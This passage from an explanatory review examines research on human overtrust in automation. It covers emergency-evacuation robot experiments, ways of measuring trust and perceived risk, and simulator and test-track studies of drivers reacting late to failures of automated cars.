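*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* describes a more dramatic example of people relying on a machine after it had failed, during a staged fire in a real building. According to Georgia Tech's own account, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the 42 volunteers were mostly students and did not know the study's true purpose. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said that it had broken down.

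The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit with red LEDs, pointing its arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The volunteers had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier. The other 16 volunteers took part in smaller tests of different failures. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions and three left by the marked exit, so 11 of the 16 people in the smaller tests must have followed it. In one of these tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

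These people had even less reason for renewed confidence than the drivers in the simulators, since the robot did nothing well between its mistake and the fire. But the experiment did not measure how their trust fell or recovered. Everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, whether it had guided them well or badly, so the results could not show a difference between the groups. People may be very willing to follow such robots. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), a similar study with 112 people and a surprise smoke alarm, about 95% of participants followed the robot to a distant and less familiar exit.

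Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, found that a robot's failure made people less willing to follow it. They recruited participants online for two experiments, each with two rounds in a virtual maze. Before each round, participants chose whether to use a guide robot. The robot led them straight to the exit, took a long detour, or stopped in a corner with no exit. It performed the same way in both rounds, but the researchers didn't tell participants this.

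In the first experiment, 106 people could earn a one-dollar bonus per round, which began to shrink after 30 seconds and disappeared after 90. In the second experiment, 129 people had 60 seconds to escape from a building in an emergency, and they "survived" only if they reached the exit in time. The analysis of the second round covers 90 people from each experiment who had used the robot in the first round.

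Reported trust fell by 53% after bad guidance in both experiments, but behaviour differed. With money at stake, 42 of 60 people used the robot again after bad guidance, compared with 25 of 30 after good guidance, a difference that could be due to chance. In the emergency, only about half used it again after bad guidance, compared with 29 of 30 after good guidance. Whether the robot had taken a detour or never found the exit made no clear difference.

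Robinette and colleagues also asked people to explain their choices. The table totals the reasons listed for using the robot again after bad guidance. It omits some comments, and a person could give more than one reason.

| Reason for using the robot again | Bonus experiment | Emergency experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 15 | 13 |
| The robot was better than searching alone | 9 | 8 |
| It would do better next time | 6 | 6 |
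| They had not noticed that it performed badly | 6 | 2 |
| It moved quickly, so it seemed trustworthy | 0 | 2 |

Only some of these reasons point to overtrust. Someone who used the robot again out of curiosity may know that it is likely to fail again. Someone who thinks it is better than searching alone may be right or wrong, depending on how good they are at finding their way. Those who expected it to improve are most like the driver who discounts a swerve, and they were mistaken, because the researchers had set its performance in advance. Counting everyone who used the robot again as overtrusting it would therefore greatly exaggerate how common overtrust is.

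The people who had not noticed the failure also underestimated the risk, but they had failed to recognize the evidence rather than discounted it. In pilot tests by Robinette and colleagues, some people followed a robot for more than 15 minutes as it searched everywhere except where the exit was. Others watched a robot bump repeatedly into a wall without realizing that it was stuck. A driver would notice a 20-second swerve but might not notice that her car had detected a cyclist late.

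Ullrich and colleagues suggest that real danger may make people more likely to overtrust a robot, which would explain why people followed a faulty robot through smoke but often abandoned one in a virtual maze. The maze experiments don't support this. In the first round, before anyone had seen the robot fail, about 85% of people used it when a bonus was at stake, compared with 70% when their simulated survival was at stake. Several said they did not want to put their lives in the hands of a machine. However, nobody's life depended on the maze, and the robot also looked different in the two experiments.

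In a later virtual experiment, a robot's mistake mattered most when people had another reason to doubt it. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* reports that when a robot offered to lead people all the way to an exit, 75% followed it if it had made no earlier mistake and 60% if it had. When a crowd was running the other way, the figures were 45% and less than 12%. Some people may therefore remember a failure but act on it only when they can see an alternative. The volunteers in the smoky building had no crowd to follow, although they knew another way out.

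### Were the volunteers obeying the experimenters?

The volunteers in the building knew they were in a university study, and the robot belonged to the people running it. Anyone who suspected the fire was staged could follow the robot without believing it knew the way. Even those who thought the fire was real may have assumed that the researchers would not let their own robot lead them into danger. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* acknowledges that convincing emergencies are hard to stage because people know they are in an experiment.

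People can also obey a robot without trusting it. In the two experiments in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, participants practised a task under a coach and could say when they wanted to stop. Most participants with a robot coach carried on when it asked them to, though participants obeyed a human coach more. Those who obeyed the robot could have done so out of politeness or a sense of duty, whatever they thought of its abilities.

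The Georgia Tech researchers suggest that their robot may have become an "authority figure" under the pressure of an emergency. This only partly answers the objection, because an authority can get people to comply even while they doubt it. It can also persuade them that it knows best, in which case they may well overtrust it. Wagner favours this second interpretation, and told Georgia Tech that people seem to believe such robots know more than they really do and never make mistakes. Ullrich and colleagues add that following a robot may let people share the blame for a bad outcome, which would give them a reason to follow it even without confidence in its directions.

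Obedience is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because some volunteers questioned the robot when it made obvious errors during the fire. But the experiment can't show how many of the others trusted the robot and how many were obeying the researchers. It is strong evidence that people will rely on a machine that has just failed, but much weaker evidence that they underestimate the risk.

### What a study has to record

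To tell overtrust from a justified recovery, researchers first need the driver's estimate of the risk from before the failure. They could ask how many failures she expects in the next 1,000 km and how serious a typical one would be. They could then use the beta calculation to estimate how much failure-free driving would justify the recovery. They would also have to repeat the questions afterwards to see whether her risk estimate had returned to its earlier level along with her trust.

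They also need to know the true failure rate. Suppose the car fails once per 1,000 km and the driver has always believed this. If she ignores a failure, she has reasoned badly, but her estimate is still correct and she does not overtrust the car. A more careful driver who raised her estimate to one failure per 500 km would be too pessimistic. Discounting a failure leads to overtrust only if the true risk is higher than the driver's estimate afterwards.

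The cars in most simulator studies, like the cat-feeding robot, have no such failure rate because researchers script their failures. Ebinger and colleagues' car would not swerve again after the second early swerve, so drivers who fully regained their trust were right about the rest of the drive. Researchers could avoid this problem by having the computer produce failures at random at a chosen rate. They would then need long drives or frequent failures, and frequent failures would make the car less like those on sale.

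The driver's view of the cause matters because it determines whether she should expect the same failure again. *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust*, a study of industrial robots, offers a useful model. Participants worked with a robot on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players may not place a larger disc on a smaller one. After a block without faults, the robot showed some participants a wrong but legal position for a disc, and showed others a position that broke the rule and so made no sense. The researchers asked about trust and perceived reliability separately, before and after the failure. They also had everyone press a mock emergency button when the failure occurred, to make sure nobody missed it.

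A driver's behaviour after a failure can reveal doubts that her trust rating doesn't show. She may report full trust but look up from her video whenever the road resembles the place where the car swerved, because she remembers the failure and is allowing for it. The case is much more worrying if a driver expected one failure per 1,000 km, saw one after 10 km, and has no idea what caused it, but still expects one per 1,000 km and returns to her video. If the car actually fails once every 100 km, she is underestimating the risk tenfold.

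## How can overtrust be measured, and not just trust?

Suppose two drivers each rate their trust in the same model of car at 6 out of 7. One uses it on a dry motorway, where it hardly ever fails, and the other uses it on a road with many roadworks, which it often handles badly. The second driver is much more likely to overtrust the car. Researchers can identify overtrust from a trust score only if they compare the score with how well the car performs in the same situation.

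That comparison is hard because trust is scored on a questionnaire from 1 to 7 while a car's performance is measured as a failure rate, and there is no rule for which failure rate deserves a 6. It is easier to check whether trust changes when performance does. Chen and Liu's participants, for example, trusted the car less when it made more errors. They noticed the difference, but their trust could still have been too high at every level of reliability.

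### Questionnaires

Most researchers measure trust by asking people about it. Many use a scale of trust and distrust that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. Beggiato and colleagues used it in their road study of adaptive cruise control.

*From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025), a simulator study from South Korea, describes a criticism of this scale. Some of its terms suit trust between people better than trust in machines, and some of its statements about distrust imply that a machine could deceive someone or have intentions. A driver may disagree with such a statement because they doubt that cars have motives, rather than because they trust the car.

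The Korean researchers chose a newer questionnaire, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). People rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), including "The system is reliable", "I understand how the system will assist me" and "The system can be trusted to do its job". A driver who strongly agrees with all three can be right or wrong, depending on the car. The statement about understanding is a particular problem when studying overtrust, because a driver who has misunderstood the car may sincerely agree with the statement, which raises her trust score.

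Different scales may also measure different things. Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, used Jian and colleagues' scale alongside one by Chancey and colleagues, which covers a machine's performance, how it works and what its designers intended. Both scales have high internal consistency, meaning that a person's answers within each scale tend to agree, but the two probably capture only weakly related aspects of trust. Two studies of the same drivers could therefore reach different conclusions just because they used different questionnaires.

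Most of these scales have questions about "the system" as a whole, although a car's performance varies between situations. Some scales made for driving have questions about a single situation, like those Ayoub and colleagues asked after each video. Answers to such questions are easier to compare with what the car can do.

A few questions have a correct answer. *Driver's perceived risk in relation to automated vehicle behaviour* (Xiaolin He, 2024) reports an experiment at Delft University of Technology in which 25 people rated, from 1 to 10, how necessary it was to monitor a simulated Level 2 car. Monitoring is always necessary at Level 2, so the correct answer is 10. The average was 2.96 before the drive and 4.56 after it. If a higher number meant a greater need, as the wording suggests, most of these people badly misunderstood their job.

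Over the same drive, average trust rose from 6.84 to 7.92, while willingness to hand over control stayed at about 6.6. A researcher who asked only about trust would have missed both the misunderstanding and the fact that people's intentions had not changed.

### One question at a time

A driver can't answer nine questions while a lorry is pulling out in front of her, so researchers who want to measure her trust at that moment usually ask just one, such as how much she trusts the system from 0% to 100%.

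The Delft participants experienced 20 events on a simulated motorway, most of which involved a car merging ahead of them and then braking. After each event, the experimenter asked how dangerous it had been and how much they trusted the automation, given its performance. When Xiaolin He averaged the answers for each event across participants, perceived risk and trust had a correlation of −0.919. Across all 500 individual pairs of answers, the correlation was −0.649. Within each person's own answers, the correlation was statistically significant for only 13 of the 25 people.

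Averaging removes much of the variation between people, which makes the relationship look stronger than it is for any one driver. The weaker correlation is more relevant because overtrust occurs in individual drivers. Twelve participants gave trust ratings below 7 out of 10 only after the most dangerous type of event, in which a car cut in about five metres ahead and then braked hard. We can learn little from their ratings about how they judged the other events.

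A feeling that lasts two seconds has passed by the time participants are asked even a single question about it. The Delft participants therefore also pressed a sensor on the steering wheel, harder when they felt less safe. The average peaks from the sensor correlated almost perfectly with the average spoken ratings (0.983). But pressing the sensor added to the drivers' workload, and they sometimes forgot to do it. Liu and colleagues' trust paddles had a similar weakness.

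### What drivers do with their eyes, feet and hands

Researchers can record behaviour continuously without interrupting the driver. Hergeth and colleagues (2016), in *Keep Your Scanners Peeled*, recorded the gaze of 35 people who did a visually demanding task while a simulated car drove itself. People who reported more trust checked on the automation less often, and those whose trust grew during the session checked less over time.

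As Ebinger and colleagues note, other studies have found no such link, perhaps because trust is not the only thing that affects where people look. Gaze also has to be judged against the level of automation. A long look at a tablet may be reasonable at Level 3, but at Level 2 it is unsafe whatever the driver believes, so an eye tracker can detect dangerous reliance there without any measure of trust.

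Researchers can also record when a driver overrides the car or switches it off. In the Delft experiment, seven of the 25 participants braked at least once. On average, those seven reported more risk and less trust than the others. In individual events, harder braking went with higher perceived risk, but its link with trust was not statistically clear. The other 18 participants are harder to interpret, because they may have trusted the car, reacted too slowly or remembered that nothing could hurt them. Itoh measured when drivers braked, which at least distinguishes between drivers who all brake in the end.

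Petkac and colleagues analysed videos of 25 people in a simulated car during eight near misses. They scored hand position from 1, with both hands resting away from the wheel, to 5, with at least one hand at the top of the wheel. Following an earlier study, they took higher scores as a sign of lower trust. The car behaved identically for everyone, but the researchers told some participants to supervise it, as at Level 2, and others only to be ready to take over, as at Level 3.

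| Average score | Level 2 instructions | Level 3 instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Hand position (1 to 5) | 3.60 | 2.45 |
| Jian and colleagues' trust scale | 3.56 | 3.70 |
| Chancey and colleagues' trust scale | 6.88 | 8.53 |

Only the difference in hand position was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that behaviour may reveal aspects of trust that questionnaires miss. They suggest that participants' memory of how they felt may have faded by the time they filled in the questionnaires.

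A simpler explanation is that participants were following instructions, which told the Level 2 group, but not the Level 3 group, to keep their hands on the wheel. Petkac and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and it could account for the whole difference. The correlations between hand position and the questionnaires also give little reason to treat hand position as a measure of trust. Nearly all were weak, and the only significant one was the opposite of what we would expect, because people in the Level 3 group who reported less distrust held their hands higher (−0.65). With about a dozen people in that group and several correlations to test, this result may well be due to chance.

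### Takeover time and work on a tablet

Takeover time is the delay between a takeover request and the driver's first use of the wheel or pedals. *From Overtrust to Distrust* combined it with a measure of how much people got done while the car was driving. Its 26 student participants searched for target circles on a tablet in a simulated Level 3 car. The car issued four takeover requests, for a broken-down vehicle, roadworks, a motorway exit and a pedestrian. Participants completed the TOAST questionnaire after a five-minute practice and again after each request.

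Drivers who reported more trust found more targets per second, with a correlation of 0.431. The paper reports a probability of less than 0.001 that such a result would arise by chance. For 26 independent people, the probability would be about 0.03, so the analysis seems to have treated each person's four results as independent. The link is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported probability suggests. The number of targets found may also reflect effort or skill rather than trust, because participants had been told to do as well as they could on the tablet and some people are better at finding targets.

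Takeover times did not differ significantly between people with high and low initial trust, or between the first request and the last. The 90% confidence interval for the change from first to last ran from 0.213 seconds faster to 0.466 seconds slower. At 130 km/h a car travels about 17 metres in 0.466 seconds, so the experiment doesn't rule out a delay that could matter in an emergency.

The paper describes the drivers' trust as "calibrated" because it rose quickly and then levelled off, especially among people who started with little. But the researchers never compared the ratings with a failure rate, so they can't know whether these students ended up with the right amount of trust or too much. Part of the rise among the low-trust group may also be a statistical effect, since people whose first score is unusually low tend to score closer to the average next time.

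### Skin, heart and pupils

Bodily reactions are harder to fake than questionnaire answers. Sweat makes skin conduct electricity better, so researchers use skin conductance as a sign of arousal. In *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, Walker and colleagues (2019) found that people who reported more trust watched the road less, paid more attention to another task and had lower skin conductance.

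But a driver's skin can react to anything that excites or alarms her, such as a good film. The signal can also be unusable. At Delft, skin conductance fell outside the recording device's range for all but two participants, so the researchers dropped the measure.

Pupil size and heart rate were little better as measures for individuals in that experiment. Averaged over participants, pupils widened as perceived risk rose in 18 of the 20 events. But when the researchers compared one event with another for the same person, the correlation between pupil size and perceived risk was 0.03. Heart rate went up after events, but no more after dangerous ones than after mild ones.

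In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022) measured skin conductance, heart rate and pupil size in drivers using Level 2 automation on real roads. They conclude that all three respond to perceived risk, but not specifically enough to monitor it in single events. A neural network trained on the signals could not identify the risky moments. Even a perfect measure of fear could not show whether a driver is calm because she is safe or because she overtrusts the car.

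### Asking for a number that can be wrong

The most direct way to measure overtrust is to ask drivers how often they expect the car to fail and compare their estimates with the actual failure rate. In a simulator, researchers know this rate because they set it. They could ask, "Of the next 15 events like these, how many will the car get wrong?" On Chen and Liu's least reliable drives, the car got six out of 15 wrong, so a driver who answered "two" would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of three.

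The researchers would also have to ask how bad a typical failure would be, and to ask both questions separately for each kind of situation. The following example, with invented numbers, shows why.

A driver uses a Level 2 car in three situations. For each one, she rates her trust and estimates how often the car will fail if she does not intervene and how much loss a failure would cause. Multiplying the two estimates gives the loss she expects per encounter, which we can compare with the true figure.

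| Situation | Trust (1 to 7) | Her estimate | True figures | Her expected loss (euros) | True expected loss (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following moving traffic | 6.5 | 1 in 10,000, at 20,000 euros | 1 in 20,000, at 20,000 euros | 2 | 1 |
| Faded lane markings in rain | 3 | 1 in 100, at 5,000 euros | 1 in 100, at 5,000 euros | 50 | 50 |
| A stopped vehicle ahead | 5 | 1 in 2,000, at 40,000 euros | 1 in 500, at 100,000 euros | 20 | 200 |

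She overtrusts the car only when a stopped vehicle is ahead, where the true risk is ten times her estimate. Her trust rating there falls between her highest and lowest. In moving traffic, where she trusts the car most, she is slightly too cautious.

Asking her a single question about the whole car would have missed this. Suppose that in a month she follows moving traffic 500 times, meets faded markings in rain ten times and comes up behind one stopped vehicle. Her estimates add up to an expected loss of 1,520 euros, while the true total is 1,200. By the total, she trusts the car too little, even though she overtrusts it in the situation where a failure would do the most harm.

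In practice, her answers would be less precise. People find it hard to tell one in 2,000 from one in 10,000, and she might give a different number the next day. A twofold error may mean nothing, but a tenfold error that she repeats when asked again is hard to dismiss.

### Testing what drivers know

A quiz about the car's limits, like the one Carney and colleagues gave new owners, is easier to answer than a question about probabilities. But a total score can mislead, because mistakes can go in either direction. A driver who wrongly believes that her car will brake for a stopped lorry is likely to overtrust it, and one who wrongly believes that it can't follow a bend is likely to undertrust it, but both lose one mark. To measure overtrust, a researcher would have to count only the mistakes in which drivers overestimate the car, preferably giving more weight to those that they made confidently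 and that could lead to a serious crash. Even then, a perfect score would show only that a driver knew the system's limits, not that she had a realistic idea of how often the car malfunctions within them.

### Comparing perceived risk with computed risk

Another approach is to calculate how dangerous a situation is from the movements of the vehicles and compare the result with how dangerous it feels. The Delft group has produced several models that seem suited to this. The simplest comes from the merging experiment and predicts the perceived risk of an event on a scale from 0 to 10:

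perceived risk = 9.384 − 2.473 ln(*g*) − 0.038*y* − 0.201*b* + 0.470*s*

Here *g* is the smallest gap to the vehicle ahead in metres, *y* is the number of years the person has held a driving licence, *b* is the acceleration of the vehicle ahead, which is negative when it brakes, and *s* is a code for sex that gives women higher predicted ratings. If the smallest gap shrinks from 15 metres to 5, predicted risk rises by 2.473 × ln 3, or about 2.7 points. If the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², predicted risk rises by another 1.2 points. The model explains 94% of the variation in average ratings between events, but only 49% of the variation in individual ratings.

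*A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (2023), by He, Happee and Wang, presents a later model that also covers sideways movement. The model is based on the idea that a situation feels risky when a collision would be hard to avoid. It calculates which velocities would keep the car clear of the other vehicle, allowing for uncertainty about what both will do. It then finds the smallest change in velocity, by braking, steering or both, needed to reach one of these velocities. In the simplest case, a car doing 30 m/s behind a lorry doing 25 m/s, with no room to steer, has to slow by 5 m/s. The model also gives more weight to more severe collisions. It generally predicted people's ratings better than three existing models, but took longer to compute.

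These models would measure overtrust poorly, because they predict what people feel, not how much danger they are in. A driver whose rating is well below the prediction is less worried than most people would be. But if most people underestimate the danger, she and everyone who matches the prediction exactly may all be badly wrong. The models also can't show which groups feel too safe. More experienced drivers trusted the automation slightly more in the Delft data but slightly less in the study by Avetisyan and colleagues, and neither result shows who judged the danger more accurately.

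The proper standard for drivers' ratings would be a model of actual collision risk. One model that Xiaolin He discusses, the probabilistic driving risk field, estimates the likelihood and severity of a collision from how other vehicles might move. But nobody has established which collision probability corresponds to a rating of, say, 4 out of 10. Researchers can partly get around this by looking for two events that a driver rates the same although one is ten times as dangerous. She must have misjudged at least one of them, but researchers can't tell from the ratings alone whether she underrated the dangerous event or overrated the safer one.

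Such models also calculate the danger from traffic, not the danger that the automation will fail. A car whose camera has stopped working may be following a lorry at a safe distance with nothing visibly wrong. The computed collision risk is low and the driver feels little risk, but she may be seriously overtrusting the car.

How long a danger lasts matters as well as its peak. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, showed 2,164 people short video clips of 105 motorway events and collected 141,628 ratings of the most dangerous moment in each clip. They reconstructed how perceived risk rose and fell within each event, using typical response curves from a simulator study in which 25 people had rated risk continuously. On nine simulator events held out for testing, the reconstruction was off by an average of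 about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

In the test, two clips with the same peak could differ in how long the perceived risk lasted. A driver could therefore rate the worst moment accurately and still underestimate her exposure over the whole event. The test covered only merging followed by hard braking, so the reconstructions for other manoeuvres are less certain.

### Comparing losses with and without automation

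In a driving simulator that deducts points for mistakes, researchers can check whether a person would have done better by driving herself. They can borrow the idea of relative risk from epidemiology, where it compares how often a disease occurs in two groups. One version for automation is

relative risk = points lost with the automation on / (points lost with it off + 1)

The 1 prevents division by zero when a driver has lost no points while driving by hand. If the value is above 1, it seems she should use the automation less.

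This version can be badly misleading because it ignores how long she spent in each mode. Suppose she leaves the automation on for nine minutes and loses 18 points, then drives by hand for one minute and loses five. The ratio is 18/6, or 3, which seems to count heavily against the automation. But she lost two points a minute with it and five without it, so she was right to use it. Dividing each total by the time spent in that mode would remove most of the problem, but not all of it, because drivers tend to choose when to take over and may do so just when the road becomes difficult.

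Even a corrected ratio measures only the results of relying on the car. To measure overtrust, researchers would also have to ask the driver beforehand how many points she expected to lose with the automation and without it. If she expected the automation to halve her losses and it doubled them, she overtrusted it. Points are also a weak substitute for injuries, since no deduction is comparable to a death.

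### Can people judge their own calibration?

Overtrust would be easier to measure if people could say whether their trust was at the right level. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, asked 342 AI users in South Korea to think of one AI system they had used, such as a chatbot or a recommendation system. They rated how much they trusted it, whether their trust matched its performance, whether they could tell when to trust it and how much they relied on it.

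People who trusted their system more were more likely to think that their trust was well calibrated (a standardized coefficient of 0.631), and those who thought so relied on the system more (0.600). Rehman did not record which system each person had in mind or how well it worked. Rehman acknowledges that the study therefore measured only self-assessed calibration, and that checking real calibration requires independent evidence of performance. Rehman also notes that people who trust a system may just feel confident in their trust, even when it is excessive.

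That second possibility makes the measure almost useless for finding overtrust. A driver who knew she was underestimating the risk would normally revise her estimate, so a driver who overtrusts her car will usually say that her trust is about right.

### Fake danger and short drives

Most of these measures come from simulators, where participants know they won't be injured. Overtrust depends on a person's estimate of harm, so a participant who looks away from the virtual road may be judging the real risk to herself correctly rather than overtrusting the automation.

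Some researchers, including Ebinger and colleagues and the Ulm group, use money to give participants something to lose, whereas the Korean students received a fixed payment whatever they did. A financial penalty is useful for measuring overtrust because the researchers know exactly how much a failure costs. However, it can't reproduce the very small risk of a terrible loss that a driver faces on a motorway, and someone who would risk part of her fee might not risk serious injury.

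The other big limitation is that the studies are short. *Trust in automated vehicles* puts the average simulator study at about two hours per participant. The Korean sessions lasted about 50 minutes, and in Singh, Ziat and colleagues' *Trust and Visual Focus in Automated Vehicles* (2025), 20 people drove for 17 minutes, part of that time by hand. Such sessions can capture a first impression but not the confidence that builds over months without a failure, which is probably what leads many owners to overtrust their cars. Researchers also have to make failures far more common than they would be on the road to fit any into a short session.

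### Recommendations for better studies

*Trust in automated vehicles* says that many measures of trust lack objectivity, reliability or validity, and offers a checklist for choosing better ones. The checklist advises researchers to decide first whether to measure what people expect of the car, what they intend to do or what they actually do. Researchers should also state exactly which system and conditions they are asking about. They should measure trust before people first use the car and again whenever it is likely to change, because a single measurement can only show whether people trust one system more than another.

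The paper recommends validated questionnaires with their original wording. It accepts a single question only when there is no alternative, and in that case recommends confirming the result in later studies. It also suggests combining questionnaires with measures of behaviour, such as eye tracking, and watching for cultural differences in how readily people give positive answers.

For studies of calibration, it asks researchers to explain four more things: how they measured trust in relation to the car's performance, how they think trust and reliance are linked, how they accounted for people's experience and sense of control, and what they counted as a situation. The first matters most for overtrust. In their recent studies, the Korean researchers, Petkac and colleagues, and Rehman all measured trust with some care, but none of them compared it with a record of how often the machine failed.

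Some of this advice is hard to combine. A validated questionnaire about "the system" can't show that a driver overtrusts her car only around stopped vehicles, and repeating nine questions for every situation would interrupt the drive so often that it might change her trust. A reasonable compromise is to use the full questionnaire before and after the drive, ask one short question after each event, and have the driver estimate how often the car fails, and how serious the failures are, in a few situations chosen in advance. The single questions would be the least reliable part, but researchers could check them against the driver's gaze and her longer answers, and could compare her estimates with the car's actual record.

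## Does overtrust make drivers react late or crash?

Drivers who trust an automated car more tend to watch the road less. In several experiments they also responded later when the car failed, and in two of these they crashed more often. These effects do not always occur together. A driver who often looks away may still respond in time to a takeover request. Drivers can also respond too late without ever looking away, as those who crashed in Itoh's simulator did.

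Most of these experiments measured trust, not overtrust. But when researchers stage a failure, anyone who expects the car to handle that situation is mistaken, so high trust just before the failure is close to overtrust, though only for that situation.

### Raising and lowering trust on purpose

Trusting drivers may differ from wary ones in other ways, such as how relaxed they are, so comparing the two can't show that trust causes a late response. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich therefore tried to change people's trust. They introduced forty participants to a simulated Level 3 car, some in a way that promoted trust in it and the others in a way that lowered trust. Everyone then spent 17 minutes on a motorway, with another task to do while the car drove. Participants could take over if they wished on two occasions, and between these they had to take over to avoid a collision.

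The introductions had only a medium-sized effect on reported trust, but behaviour also differed. People who received the favourable introduction looked less at the road and the instruments and more at the task. They took over 1.15 seconds later on average, enough time for a car at 130 km/h to travel about 42 metres. Six of them hit the obstacle, while nobody in the other group did. If the groups were the same size, a difference this large would arise by chance only about once in 50 experiments.

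This is good evidence that what drivers hear about a car can affect whether they crash, but weaker evidence that trust was the reason. An introduction to the car can also change drivers' behaviour without changing their trust. A driver who hears that the car can handle nearly everything may take this as permission to look at a screen, whatever she believes about the risk.

According to the published summary, the odds of overruling the car unnecessarily were 3.65 to 5 times higher among people who had received the favourable introduction. This result fits poorly with the others, and more trust should make drivers overrule a car less often, so the summary may have the groups reversed.

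A French study also found that drivers who trusted automation from the start spent less time monitoring the road and more time on other activities than distrustful drivers did. Trust rose in both groups as they gained experience.

### Slower responses to a failure

Payre (2015), in *Conduite complètement automatisée*, examined whether trust makes drivers react more slowly when the automation stops working. The experiment also appeared in English as *Fully automated driving* (2016). In a simulator, 69 drivers practised with an automated car for three minutes. One group only switched the automation on and later took back control. The other group did more in the same time, including an extra takeover.

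Both groups then completed the same 18-minute drive at 130 km/h. Towards the end, an alarm sounded, a message announced a system failure, and the car stopped steering and gradually slowed. Nobody explicitly told the drivers to take over.

Drivers took 4.3 seconds on average to use the wheel or a pedal. In the group with simple practice, those who reported more trust responded later. The correlation was 0.63, so trust could account for about 40% of the variation in their response times. In the group with extra practice, the correlation was −0.08, close to zero. The two groups' average response times, 4.4 and 4.1 seconds, did not clearly differ. The extra practice seems to have weakened the link between trust and response time without making drivers much faster overall.

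Payre attributes the slow responses of the most trusting drivers to overtrust. This is plausible, because someone who has never considered that the car might fail may need longer to make sense of an alarm. But participants rated their trust only after the drive, having already experienced the failure, and one of the six statements they rated was about their own ability to take back control.

Payre also notes that some participants may have thought the message meant the simulator had broken down. If they were waiting for an experimenter to restart the computer, their late responses would have little to do with trust in the car.

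Earlier in the same drive, while the automated car was overtaking, another vehicle unexpectedly pulled out in front of it. Only six of the 69 drivers took control, and trust did not clearly predict which drivers did. The car could brake in time by itself, so the drivers who did not intervene also avoided a collision. If the researchers had counted every failure to intervene as overtrust, they would have included drivers who had judged the car correctly.

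At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, 24 people used a simulated car that stopped reliably at stop signs until the final drive, when it failed to stop at one. During the earlier drives, participants pressed the brake pedal whenever they felt the car was going too fast. The pedal did nothing, but the researchers treated the time people spent pressing it as a sign of distrust.

Five of the 23 drivers in the analysis counted as late because they had not braked by the stop line. They had given the reliable car an average trust rating of 2.42, compared with 1.68 among those who braked in time. A statistical model divided the drivers into two clusters. In the slower cluster of eight, drivers who had pressed the brake less on earlier drives responded later, but the other 15 showed no such link.

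These trust ratings came before the failure, so the failure can't have influenced them. But only five drivers reacted late, and the model used the response times both to form the clusters and to test for a link within them. The researchers had also told participants that the car was fully self-driving and would stop at junctions. Drivers who waited for it to stop did overtrust it, but perhaps only because they believed what they were told.

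### Crashing while looking at the obstacle

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested whether drivers who watch the road are ready to act. Their 106 participants, all Volvo employees, supervised a real car on a test track as it followed another vehicle for half an hour at up to 70 km/h. The vehicle ahead then swerved, revealing an obstacle in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, about three seconds before the car would hit it.

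In the first experiment, 30 people received only general instructions, and the car braked for the obstacle by itself. Six steered away, but only one did so before the car braked. During the drive, 11 of the 30 had taken their eyes off the road for more than eight seconds at a time. One was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

In the other two experiments, the car did not brake for the obstacle. Drivers knew more about its limits and received reminders if they looked away for too long. Some also received reminders to hold the wheel.

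| Preparation | Reminders | Drivers | Drivers who hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | To watch the road | 16 | 5 |
| Classroom training | To watch the road | 30 | 7 |
| Classroom training | To watch the road and hold the wheel | 30 | 9 |

Altogether, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed. Victor and colleagues report that these drivers had their eyes on the obstacle. Seven of the nine in the bottom row also had their hands on the wheel. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.24 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.84 among those who didn't. Many said they had expected the car to act, or had realized too late that it wouldn't.

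An attentive driver could crash by waiting to see whether the car will brake. At 70 km/h, a car three seconds from an obstacle is about 58 metres away. If it brakes hard, at 8 m/s², it needs about 24 metres to stop, so the driver has about 1.8 seconds to start braking. If she waits one second, she has only 0.8 seconds left. She could still steer around the obstacle, but she would have to decide quickly.

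The trust ratings are less convincing because drivers gave them after the event. A driver who has just hit an obstacle without braking may cite trust in the car to explain it. Some participants also said that a collision was probably harmless because this was a controlled test. They had good reason to think so, since a safety driver was on board and the obstacle was inflatable or made of rubbish. If they were right, they did not underestimate the risk of harm.

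Drivers hit the rubbish bag about as often as the inflatable car, though (13 of 46 cases versus eight of 30), so they do not seem to have treated the bag as less important.

Distraction may have contributed to some of the crashes. In the last experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed glanced away during the final five seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash. The drivers who glanced away could have seen the obstacle and still lost time. Nobody drove the course by hand, so we can't tell how many people would have hit the obstacle without automation.

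The group with the two-page manual had also seen the car make an obvious mistake when it drifted into the next lane about 15 minutes before the bag appeared. Six of the 16 drivers did not steer it back. Despite this warning, five drivers later hit the bag. Victor and colleagues suggest that trust may have returned in the meantime, or that an error of one kind does little to prepare drivers for another. It is hard to choose between these explanations because there is no trust rating from just after the drift.

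### Is trust the cause?

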